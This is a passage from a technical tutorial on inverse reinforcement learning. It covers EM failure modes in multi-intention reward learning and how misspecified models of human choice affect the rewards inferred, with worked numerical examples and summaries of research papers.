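An inner IRL method that does not maximise the weighted likelihood can also lower A, so the analyst should compute the likelihood after every iteration and keep the best solution so far.

### A start that never moves

If both intentions in the four-person example start at P(L) = 0.55 with equal shares, every responsibility is 0.5, because each person's choices are equally probable under both. The M-step then assigns half of everyone's choices to each intention and returns 22/40 = 0.55 for both, so EM converges immediately. The log-likelihood is −27.53, compared with −22.47 for the separated solution. Any other start with two identical intentions reaches the same point after one iteration.

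This point is a saddle. Moving both probabilities together lowers the likelihood, but moving them apart raises it, because the four people differ more than chance would explain. The squared deviations of their counts from the average of 5.5 add up to 37, while four people with the same P(L) of 0.55 would give about 9.9. Near the saddle, each iteration multiplies the gap between the intentions by 37/9.9 = 3.7. Starting from probabilities of 0.56 and 0.54, EM moves to 0.59 and 0.51, then 0.68 and 0.42, then 0.83 and 0.27.

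Dempster and colleagues noted that a small random perturbation is enough for EM to leave a saddle point. Sampling the responsibilities has the same effect. But if the people differed only slightly more than chance would explain, the gap between the intentions might grow by a factor of only 1.1 per iteration. After ten iterations, as in the 2011 experiments, the gap would be only 2.6 times its initial size, and the intentions could look identical because the run was short.

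Exact saddles are unlikely to explain most bad runs. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2016) proves that a gradient version of EM, started at random on a Gaussian mixture, has zero probability of ending at a strict saddle (one with an upward-curving direction). The poor solutions this algorithm often finds are therefore most likely local maxima. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that the same holds for ordinary EM.

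### Duplicates that hide a merged group

A local maximum can look like a harmless duplicate cluster. Suppose six people make 100 choices each and pick L 90, 90, 50, 50, 10 and 10 times. EM fits three intentions, two starting with a probability of picking L near 0.9 and the third with 0.3. The first two share the people who picked L 90 times, and both settle at 0.9. EM assigns the other four people to the third, which stays at 0.3 and describes none of them.

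The log-likelihood is −313.2, compared with −275.3 for intentions at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Yet neither duplicate can move to the people with 50 Ls, because those people's choices are about e⁴² times as probable at 0.3 as at 0.9, so a duplicate's responsibility for them is almost zero. A small perturbation does not help. Longer trajectories make the problem worse by making the responsibilities more extreme.

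The three copies in the 2011 puddle experiment were harmless because the model had five intentions for only two experts. Deleting a duplicate and adding its share to the other copy leaves the likelihood unchanged whether the duplicate is harmless or the model has merged distinct groups, so deleting it does not reveal which is the case. A better check is to refit the duplicate to the trajectories that the model explains worst and run EM again. In the six-person example, this separates the merged group and raises the log-likelihood by 38.

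### Weights that grow without limit

If someone picks L ten times out of ten, the log-likelihood is 10 log p, where p is the model's probability of L, and its slope with respect to the weight θ is 10(1 − p). The slope is positive at every finite θ, so the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows. Gradient ascent from zero with a step size of 0.1 reaches about 4.6 after 100 steps and 6.9 after 1,000. The weight after 1,000 steps implies a much stronger preference for L, even though the data are the same.

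The weights also diverge in longer tasks whenever some reward makes every recorded action the only best one. Scaling up that reward brings the probability of each recorded action closer to 1, so no finite weights maximise the likelihood. A few mistakes in the recorded actions make the estimate finite but unstable. With one R in 1,000 choices, θ is 6.9, and with two it is 6.2.

Mixtures make diverging weights more likely because an intention can end up with a single trajectory. Most states occur only once in a short trajectory, so it may contain no contradictory choices to limit the weights. Once the weights are large, other trajectories are unlikely to be assigned to that cluster. For example, nine Ls and one R are about 35 times less probable at θ = 6.9, where P(L) ≈ 0.999, than at P(L) = 0.85, although both intentions favour L. The cluster's large reward can also dominate the averaged reward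 that an assistant uses for a new person.

The convergence theorems also do not cover diverging weights. The version Neath presents requires the set of parameters whose likelihood is at least as high as the starting point's to be closed and bounded. In the ten-out-of-ten example, this set is unbounded.

A prior on the weights stops them from diverging. Dempster and colleagues showed that if the M-step maximises A plus the logarithm of the prior, the sum of the log-likelihood and the log-prior never falls. With a standard normal prior, the slope is zero where θ = 10(1 − p), which gives θ = 1.63 and P(L) = 0.84. The size of the estimate depends heavily on the prior, because ten identical choices show which action the person prefers but put no upper limit on how strongly. With a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, θ is 3.28.

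### Mixtures that the data cannot determine

The labels on intentions are arbitrary, so K different intentions give K! equally good solutions, or 120 for five intentions. This is harmless unless results are averaged over runs. One run may return 0.85 and 0.25 for the four people, and another 0.25 and 0.85. Averaging them gives 0.55 for both, which is the saddle point. Intentions should therefore be matched across runs before any comparison. Snoswell and colleagues match learned intentions to true ones by the value lost under each pairing, and can split an intention's share between several matches when the numbers of learned and true intentions differ.

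Duplicates create a different ambiguity, because two identical intentions can divide their combined share in any proportion without changing the likelihood. Dempster and colleagues call such a set of equally good solutions a ridge. Their theorem can be used to prove that EM converges to a single point on it.

Short trajectories can leave the intentions undetermined. The clearest results concern rankings. In the Plackett–Luce model, a person ranks options by making a Boltzmann choice from all of them, then from those that remain, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that rankings of m options cannot always identify k groups of people if m is at most 2k − 1. Identifying two groups therefore requires at least four options, and four are enough.

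Partial rankings can fit two different pairs of groups equally well, as an example in *MoPLEx* (2026) shows. Half the people rank four options A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If each person ranks only three of the options, the data look the same as if the two halves had ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The partial rankings show how many people prefer A to B and how many prefer C to D, but not whether they are the same people. Trajectories that each cover only part of a town can leave the same ambiguity, and recording more of them does not resolve it. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) reports that even everyone's first choice from the full list, combined with comparisons of pairs, can be insufficient to identify two groups.

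These are worst-case results. With ten options, identification can fail for six or more groups, but the 2016 theorem implies that for up to 24 groups it fails only for exceptional combinations of preferences. Sharing reward weights across many states can also help identification, because a choice in one part of town is evidence about preferences elsewhere.

An ambiguous trajectory is a smaller problem. If two intentions are equally common, and people pick L with probability 0.85 under the first and 0.25 under the second, then someone who makes one choice and picks L is assigned to the first with a responsibility of 0.77. The intentions can still be estimated well from other people's longer trajectories.

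### When runs disagree

If several runs on the same log return different rewards, the analyst should first run each to convergence, match the cluster labels across runs and compare the total log-likelihoods on the training data.

| Result | Likely cause | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal likelihoods, same policies | Potential shaping or another ambiguity in the reward | Anchor actions, fewer features or a second environment |
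| Equal likelihoods, different policies or shares | Mixture not identified | Longer trajectories or fewer intentions |
| Unequal likelihoods | Local optimum or saddle in the lower run | More starts, or a better one |
| Likelihood almost constant, weights still growing | Diverging fit | A prior on the weights |

Two log-likelihoods count as equal only if they agree to the precision of the computation. A gap of 5, as in the stuck start, is strong evidence for the higher solution, but with a gap of 0.1 the higher solution makes the record only 1.1 times as probable as the lower one does. The lower run may still be at a local optimum in that case, but the data give little reason to prefer the higher one.

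Snoswell and colleagues report that many local optima of their mixtures had nearly equal likelihoods but differed greatly in the quality of their rewards. Their evidence is an average negative log-likelihood on test data of 20.05 for random starts and 19.65 for better ones, with uncertainties of about 0.7, but these uncertainties include differences between randomly generated worlds. If the figures are averages per demonstration, as their size suggests, a gap of 0.40 becomes 40 over 100 demonstrations, which would be decisive when comparing two runs in the same world.

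### Restarts, held-out data and warm starts

The simplest remedy for local optima is to restart EM and keep the run with the highest training likelihood. If one start in 20 succeeds, 100 starts will almost certainly include a success, but if only one in 100 succeeds, all 100 will fail 37% of the time. In Choi and Kim's *Mario Bros.* test, 100 restarts did not recover the players. Either good starts were rare or the best-fitting solution did not group the trajectories by player. Comparing the best run's likelihood with that of the correct grouping would show which.

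Held-out likelihood helps guard against overfitting and diverging weights. One unexpected R lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 at θ = 6.9, but by only 1.8 at θ = 1.63. Held-out likelihood is less reliable for choosing the number of intentions. When Snoswell and colleagues varied this number in a problem with three true intentions, the negative log-likelihood generally rose with it, so choosing the number by that score would have given too few, although clustering was most accurate at three.

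LiMIIRL's remedy is a *warm start*, which replaces random starting values with an informed guess. It clusters the trajectories by their feature totals, using a method such as k-means, and sets each intention's initial share to its group's share of the trajectories. The initial reward weights are either the group's average feature totals or a maximum-likelihood fit to the group. EM then runs as usual. In the four-person example, clustering by the number of Ls puts the people with 9 and 8 in one group and those with 3 and 2 in the other, and fitting each group gives 0.85 and 0.25 before EM starts.

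The theory covers the version with average features and maximum entropy IRL. It bounds ε, the average total change in a trajectory's responsibilities in the next EM iteration, by

2δ + (1 − δ) × 2(K − 1) / (β_sep + K − 1)

δ is an upper bound on the share of trajectories in each group that are atypical or misplaced, and β_sep grows exponentially with the separation between groups. With three intentions, δ = 0.05 and β_sep = 100, ε is at most 0.14; its maximum possible value is 2. The paper calls such a start "ε-optimal", but a small ε does not by itself imply a high likelihood. For example, the stuck start at 0.55 has an ε of zero. The theorem is useful because it assumes that the initial clustering is mostly right, and the bound then implies that EM largely keeps that clustering.

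Snoswell and colleagues tested the warm start on random grids with three intentions, each a preference for a different type of terrain, and on taxi trips in Porto, where the states were 292,604 road segments. A perfect grouping has a clustering error of zero.

| Problem | Starting weights | EM iterations | Time | Clustering error | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | Fitted to each group | 3.4 | 33 s | 0.03 | 3.70 |
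| Grids | Average features | 5.1 | 22 s | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Grids | Random | 17.2 | 137 s | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| Taxis | Fitted to each group | 1.2 | 68 min | – | – |
| Taxis | Average features | 4.2 | 243 min | – | – |
| Taxis | Random | 3.3 | 198 min | – | – |

On the grids, the warm start with fitted weights did about as well as a method given the true labels, which lost 3.65 in value. The saving in iterations is well beyond the uncertainty, but the 95% intervals for value lost overlap slightly. For the taxis, the warm start with average features saved nothing, which the researchers attribute to poorly separated groups. The one with fitted weights saved about 130 minutes, but all three methods took 58 to 60 minutes per iteration, which suggests that the times leave out the initial fits.

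If some trips are much longer than others, clustering by feature totals, such as minutes and traffic lights, may also separate long trips from short ones instead of grouping drivers by taste. EM can correct some of these errors, but a bad warm start can lead it to a local optimum.

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate clustering from reward learning completely. They train a neural network to summarise each trajectory, group similar summaries without fixing the number of groups, and then fit one reward per group. They argue that when clustering and reward learning depend on each other, a failure in one spreads to the other and is hard to diagnose. Their method clustered better and learned better rewards than Ess-InfoGAIL, an adversarial method that needs the number of groups in advance. That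 comparison does not show that their method outperforms EM with a warm start. The reward fits cannot correct the groups once they are fixed, so two routes to the same goal may remain separate intentions.

### What convergence theory requires

Modern theory gives conditions under which EM finds the true parameters instead of just a stationary point. *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm* (Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu, 2014) first analyses EM with unlimited data and then accounts for sampling error. *Learning Mixtures of Experts with EM* (Fruytier, Mokhtari and Sanghavi, 2024) summarises the main conditions of this framework. The M-step objective must be strongly curved, so that it has one clear maximum, and it must satisfy *first-order stability*, which limits how much errors in the current parameters can distort the next M-step. If EM starts close enough to the truth, each iteration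 then shrinks the error by at least a fixed factor. With finite data, EM ends in a small region around the truth.

A few models have stronger guarantees. For a mixture of two linear regressions with opposite coefficients, *Global Convergence of EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Two Component Linear Regression* (2018) proves that the unwanted fixed points orthogonal to the true coefficients are saddles, not local maxima. The result closest to IRL, by Fruytier and colleagues, covers two logistic experts with opposite coefficients. A logistic expert makes the same kind of choice as a Boltzmann policy in a one-step problem with two actions. The guarantee is local and requires a high enough signal-to-noise ratio.

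None of these theorems covers a mixture of intentions in a sequential task. In such a task, the reward weights affect every choice through planning, and when transitions are random, the likelihood may not be concave even for a single reward. Potential shaping can also leave directions in which the likelihood has no curvature, so the condition on the M-step fails. A proof looks most promising when transitions are deterministic, the reward is linear in features that rule out such directions, and the trajectories are long and come from clearly different intentions. EM would still need to start near the true parameters, and LiMIIRL's bound ensures this only if the initial clustering is already mostly correct.

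## When the demonstrator does not choose as the model assumes

Most of the methods described so far assume that the demonstrator follows a Boltzmann policy, has correct beliefs about the environment and uses a known discount factor. People misjudge probabilities, look only a few steps ahead and repeat the same mistakes. An analyst who ignores this can infer a reward that predicts behaviour well but is still wrong.

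### The closest fit

The model is misspecified when none of its rewards reproduces the demonstrator's true behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the expected loss of a candidate reward is the entropy of the demonstrator's behaviour plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that behaviour to the reward's policy. The entropy is the same for every candidate, so with enough data maximum likelihood still converges to the reward whose policy has the smallest divergence.

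For the commuter who uses the ring road on seven trips in ten, the centre on three and the river road on none, the best fit, k = 1.32, has a divergence of 0.975 − 0.611 = 0.364 per trip. More trips make the estimate of k more precise but do not reduce the divergence. They do make the poor fit easier to detect, because a record of 100 trips is about e³⁶ times as probable under the commuter's actual frequencies as under the model.

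Other errors cannot be detected from the model's fit. Suppose a driver with k = 0.5 chooses between the ring road (15 minutes, no lights) and the centre (11 minutes, four lights), but wrongly believes that the centre takes 13 minutes. To this driver both routes are worth −15, so each gets half the trips. An analyst who uses the true time of 11 minutes infers k = 1, which reproduces the behaviour exactly. But if a satnav corrects the driver's belief, the driver will take the centre on 88% of trips, while the model still predicts 50%. An assistant using k = 1 would also reject a route that saves a minute and a half but adds two lights, although this driver would prefer it.

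*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* uses the term behavioural misspecification for any policy that the assumed decision rule did not generate, even when the model fits that policy perfectly, as it does here. The fitted reward is still well defined, but it need not be the agent's own. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, warns that a reward can similarly absorb beliefs and constraints when the analyst omits something from the state.

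### A reward paired with a way of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the demonstrator's rule for choosing actions as a second unknown. They call it a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Behaviour can rule out pairs of a planner and a reward, but it cannot rule out any reward without an assumption about the planner, since one possible planner returns the observed policy for every reward.

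A less artificial pair of explanations fits the 8-in-10 example equally well. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 1.386 in favour of L, the person likes L and picks it with probability 0.8. With β = −1 and the same difference in favour of R, the person likes R but usually picks the wrong action, so the probability of L is again 0.8. The log-likelihood is −5.00 in both cases, but an assistant would always choose L for the first person and R for the second.

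The same reversal works in longer tasks. Changing the signs of both β and the reward changes the sign of every value in the soft Bellman equation, so β times the action value stays the same. Because this holds in every environment, observing the agent in a second environment does not resolve the sign ambiguity, although it can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Three strange pairs do very well by this measure:

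- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each observed action and 0 for the rest;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Any pair that reproduces the behaviour can be used to compute the policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three pairs needs only that program and a few extra lines. A realistic account would also have to specify a person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay for chocolate and why it shifts their price for wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue from psychology, without proving it, that the realistic pair is probably more complex than the strange ones. The reversed pair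 needs no such argument, because adding two minus signs barely lengthens any program.

They conclude that the analyst needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable choice, and that observation alone cannot supply these. People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. Requiring β to be positive is a normative assumption that few people would object to, and it removes the reversed pair. But it does not help with the driver above, who might dislike traffic lights or might be wrong about the time. Most practical disputes are like the driver's case, in that both explanations describe a fairly sensible person.

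Evidence about how a person decides can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, and Bob is betting as if he had the one hand that beats it. If she calls, she may want his money and think, given the odds, that he doesn't have that hand, or she may want him to win and think, given his confidence, that he does. The two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could reveal which reward she had, provided the variables meant what their names suggested. Finding equivalent variables in a brain is much harder.

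Behaviour in tasks where the reward is already known can also provide evidence about the demonstrator's beliefs. Rawat and Rust note that a policy does not contain enough information to identify rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together, but that beliefs can become identifiable once the reward is known. For instance, an experimenter could pay drivers for each minute saved and, assuming they want the money, learn from their choices how long they think each route takes.

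### Which errors are tolerable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which incorrect models of the demonstrator's choices do no harm with unlimited demonstrations. Under the weaker of their two standards, the fitted reward must have the same best policies as the true reward. The stricter standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

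| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann policy, ordinary action values | Any, if every action has some probability and the best actions have the most | Wrong β |
| Boltzmann policy, soft Bellman equation | Wrong β, and others with no simple description | Wrong β |

Suppose someone takes the best of three routes half the time but takes the worst more often than the second best. A Boltzmann model with ordinary action values ranks the two inferior routes wrongly but still ranks the best one first. The soft Bellman equation does not guarantee this, because a soft planner may favour a slightly worse action that leads to more options.

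As in the 8-in-10 example, a wrong β only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to new environments, provided the rescaled weights stay within the range the analyst allows. It also proves that if the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, the learned reward transfers as well as the demonstrator does, apart from the usual sampling error. Neither result covers a demonstrator whose β changes from state to state, such as a driver who is careful in town and careless on the motorway.

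None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use a distance between rewards that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They show that any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. At that distance, the rewards, once standardised, are 60 degrees apart. The same holds for errors in the transition probabilities, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends that result to every policy that can be computed from optimal action values.

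The two rooms show how a tiny error can do this. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its action leads to B, and chooses B 73% of the time. Its discount factor is 0.50, but the analyst assumes 0.51. Under 0.51, the true reward still fits the behaviour, and so does every shaped version of it. One version has a potential of 1,000 at B, which adds 1,000 to the reward of every action taken in B and subtracts 0.51 × 1,000 = 510 from every action that leads there. These changes cancel when the discount factor is 0.51. When it is 0.50, the 1,000 is worth only 500 one step earlier, which leaves a penalty of 10 for each arrival in B. An assistant that plans with this reward and the correct discount factor would avoid the room that the agent prefers.

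With a potential of 10, the penalty would be 0.1 and the preference for B would remain. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution when rewards can take any value in every state. An anchor action, a few well-chosen features or a prior that favours small rewards may rule out the worst cases. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards could help, if the restriction does not exclude the true reward.

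They also prove that no continuous model of choice is robust to every small change in the observed policy. If a person picks L 50.1% of the time, the fitted reward favours L, and at 49.9% it favours R. Their distance measure ignores scale, so it treats these two rewards as complete opposites. The wrong choice makes little difference to someone so close to indifferent, unless the same reward is used to predict behaviour where the stakes are higher.

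### When the reward error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, report one pessimistic and one optimistic result. They measure the error in the model of the demonstrator's choices by the model's divergence from the true policy, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward weights.

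Hong and colleagues' pessimistic theorem applies to continuous actions. For any assumed model, log and tolerance, they construct a demonstrator who stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and under every reward, yet the squared error between the true and fitted weights exceeds half its largest possible value. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. If the reward parameter is below 0.001, the demonstrator hugely favours a very narrow interval around the logged action. The interval is too narrow to affect overall behaviour much, but the logged action is overwhelming evidence that the parameter is below 0.001, and the analyst's model doesn't account for this. Hong and colleagues note that real biases are unlikely to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

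The optimistic theorem assumes that exactly one reward fits best and that the log-probability of every action is *strongly concave* in the weights, meaning it curves downwards by at least c in every direction. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error of the weights is at most 2/c times the divergence, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

Suppose a person's reward difference in favour of L is 1.386, but a habit lowers the probability of L from 0.80 to 0.75. The divergence is 0.0074. The analyst infers a reward difference of 1.099, so the squared error is 0.083. If the allowed rewards lie between these two values, c is 0.16 and the bound is 0.092, which is close to the actual squared error.

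The concavity condition is demanding because, as stated, it requires every choice to carry information about every weight. It fails when two routes have the same number of lights, since a driver's choice between them gives no information about k. The bounds for particular biases can also be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound on the divergence is 7.3, while a model that picks among the four actions at random never has a divergence above log 4 = 1.39.

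In their experiments, the reward error grew gradually with the divergence. They simulated people who underestimated randomness or planned too few steps ahead in grids, and people who misjudged thrust in the game Lunar Lander. They also collected games from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. They improved the model of these players in steps, each time mixing in more of a policy cloned from their play, and the inferred reward improved steadily. In practice, a better model might correct one bias but not another, so progress could be less smooth.

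Each experiment had only one unknown number, either the reward for the goal or the position of the landing pad, so the reward could not include the large potentials that the negative theorems rely on. Skalse and Abate object that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, and that rewards with similar weights can imply opposite preferences. A reward with a few features falls between the cases covered by the experiments and the theorems. The analyst can test such a reward by refitting it with slightly different discount factors and transition probabilities and checking whether the recommended policy changes.

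Assuming the wrong model of choice can harm reward inference more than the demonstrator's irrationality does. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference using the correct type of bias with inference that always assumed a Boltzmann policy with β = 10. In random MDPs and a simulated driving task, the loss from the wrong assumption far exceeded the differences between biases. In one grid, a person who looked at most four steps ahead saw only the nearer of two rewards and went to it. Under the Boltzmann model, this was evidence that the distant reward was not much larger. When the inference used the correct bias, some irrational demonstrators revealed more about their rewards than rational ones did.

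Later work studies demonstrators who are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier methods for learning people's shortcomings assume a policy that stays fixed. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) tests what happens when the analyst is wrong about how such a learner chooses. In simulations of up to 2,000 rounds, the analyst received the learner's exact choice probabilities, so there was no sampling noise. Converting these probabilities to values with the wrong choice function still left an error that a longer log would not have removed.

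### Learning the bias along with the reward

The alternative to assuming a bias is to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a grid and a reward and returning a policy. The trained network can also be used to infer a reward, by adjusting the reward with gradient steps until the network's output matches the demonstrator's policy.

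Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an analyst cannot infer both the demonstrator's planner and the reward from behaviour without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in all similar tasks, and add one of two other assumptions. The first is that the analyst knows the reward in some tasks and can train the planner on those. The second is that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so the analyst first trains the planner to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusts it together with the reward.

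They simulated 12 demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids: an optimal agent, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. Each test used 8,000 demonstrations, of which 7,000 had known rewards in the first version. The table gives the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column gives the share of the optimal agent's actions that each method predicted on new grids.

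| Planner | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal agent | Noisy optimal agent | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 61.3 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 59.8 |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 62.0 |
| Network, starts as optimal and adapts | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 63.6 |
| Network, learned with no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
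| Exact soft value iteration | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 25.7 |

The network with no starting assumption predicted actions best but recovered almost nothing of the reward, because nothing favoured a planner that seeks reward over one that avoids it. Exact soft value iteration predicted the optimal agent's actions worst, yet the reward it inferred was the most useful. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between methods when the planner is also unknown.

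Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning the demonstrator's bias was small compared with the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. This holds for the optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner led by about ten points. But across all 12 demonstrators, both successful learned planners beat the exact planner, because it failed badly on some of the noisy ones. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may plan differently from one task to the next.

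### Estimating each person's skill

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use a simpler model of error. Their method, IRLEED, requires each trajectory to be labelled with its demonstrator. All demonstrators share the reward weights θ, but demonstrator i has their own inverse temperature β_i and bias ε_i, and acts on the weights θ + ε_i.

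The likelihood depends only on the product β_i(θ + ε_i). Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that setting θ to zero and giving each person a completely separate reward therefore fits as well as the true parameters. Their neural-network version penalises large biases to discourage this solution.

Penalising the biases amounts to assuming that they cancel out across people. Suppose three people have β = 1 and act as though L were worth 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4 more than R. With a squared penalty, the estimated difference in the shared reward is the average, 1.2. If the three people overrate L by 1 on average, the true difference is 0.2, but the estimate is still 1.2. In the grid simulations, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the biases from a distribution centred on zero, so errors of this kind could arise only by chance.

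In grid worlds with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better than those of maximum entropy IRL, averaged over 121 combinations of bias and noise. In Lunar Lander, the noisy and biased demonstrators averaged 46% of the best demonstrator's score, while IRLEED reached 128% of that score and IQ-Learn 68%. In the Atari game Space Invaders, adding human games to those of a trained agent raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910, while IQ-Learn stayed at about 755. But the human games came from browser screenshots with different colours and timing, so IRLEED's bias terms for each demonstrator may have captured recording differences instead of human error. Outside the grid worlds, the researchers measured only the policies' scores, not whether the learned rewards were right.

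*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also combines demonstrations from people who share a reward, but it fixes each person's β in advance. This avoids one ambiguity and requires the analyst to know how skilled each person is.

### When EM mistakes a bias for a goal

A mixture of intentions with a single fixed β can account for differences between people only through different rewards. EM can therefore fit a separate intention to people who are less skilled or who consistently make the same mistake.

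Suppose everyone values option L at 2 more than option R, and option M at 1 more than option N. Careful people have β = 1 and pick L 88% of the time and M 73% of the time. Careless people have β = 0.25 and pick L 62% of the time and M 56% of the time. With β fixed at 1 and enough choices per person, EM finds two intentions. The estimated reward differences are 2 and 1 for the careful group and 0.5 and 0.25 for the careless group, so the careless people appear to have weaker preferences.

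The 2-to-1 ratio is the same in both groups, which suggests a difference in skill. Under the soft Bellman equation, lower skill shrinks all the weights by the same factor, while a different goal usually changes their proportions. The analyst can fit a restricted mixture, with one reward for everyone and a separate positive β for each cluster, and compare it with the full mixture on held-out trajectories. With ten weights and three clusters, the restricted mixture has 12 free parameters besides the shares, and the full one has 30. If the restricted mixture predicts as well, the data give no reason to believe in separate goals. (They still cannot distinguish a careless person from one who cares less about everything.)

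This check could be useful for the trials that Zhu and colleagues labelled "disengaged", where the mice may have had the same goal as under "exploitation" but pursued it less reliably. But low skill cannot explain the choices of the four people who made ten each, because it moves the probability of L towards one half and never past it, so it cannot turn 0.85 into 0.25.

A consistent bias is harder to detect because it can also change the proportions of the weights. In the shared car, one commuter seemed not to mind traffic lights (k = 0) and went through the centre on 87% of trips, while the other minded them a lot (k = 2). Perhaps the first minds them just as much but doesn't know that the centre has any. EM would return the same two intentions in either case, and more trips of the same kind would not distinguish the two explanations.

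A display showing the number of lights on each route would help distinguish the two explanations. If the first commuter doesn't mind lights, the ring road will stay at 1.6% of trips. If the commuter didn't know about them, it will rise to 87%. A single ring-road trip after the change is therefore about 55 times as likely if the commuter didn't know, provided the commuter reads the display and believes it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a similar idea to inattention, collecting extra demonstrations from people aimed at what is in doubt, then fitting one shared reward with separate measures of rationality.

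Tasks with a known reward offer another test. If the analyst pays both commuters only for arriving quickly, a difference in taste for traffic lights should have little effect on their choices, but a false belief about journey times should still affect them.
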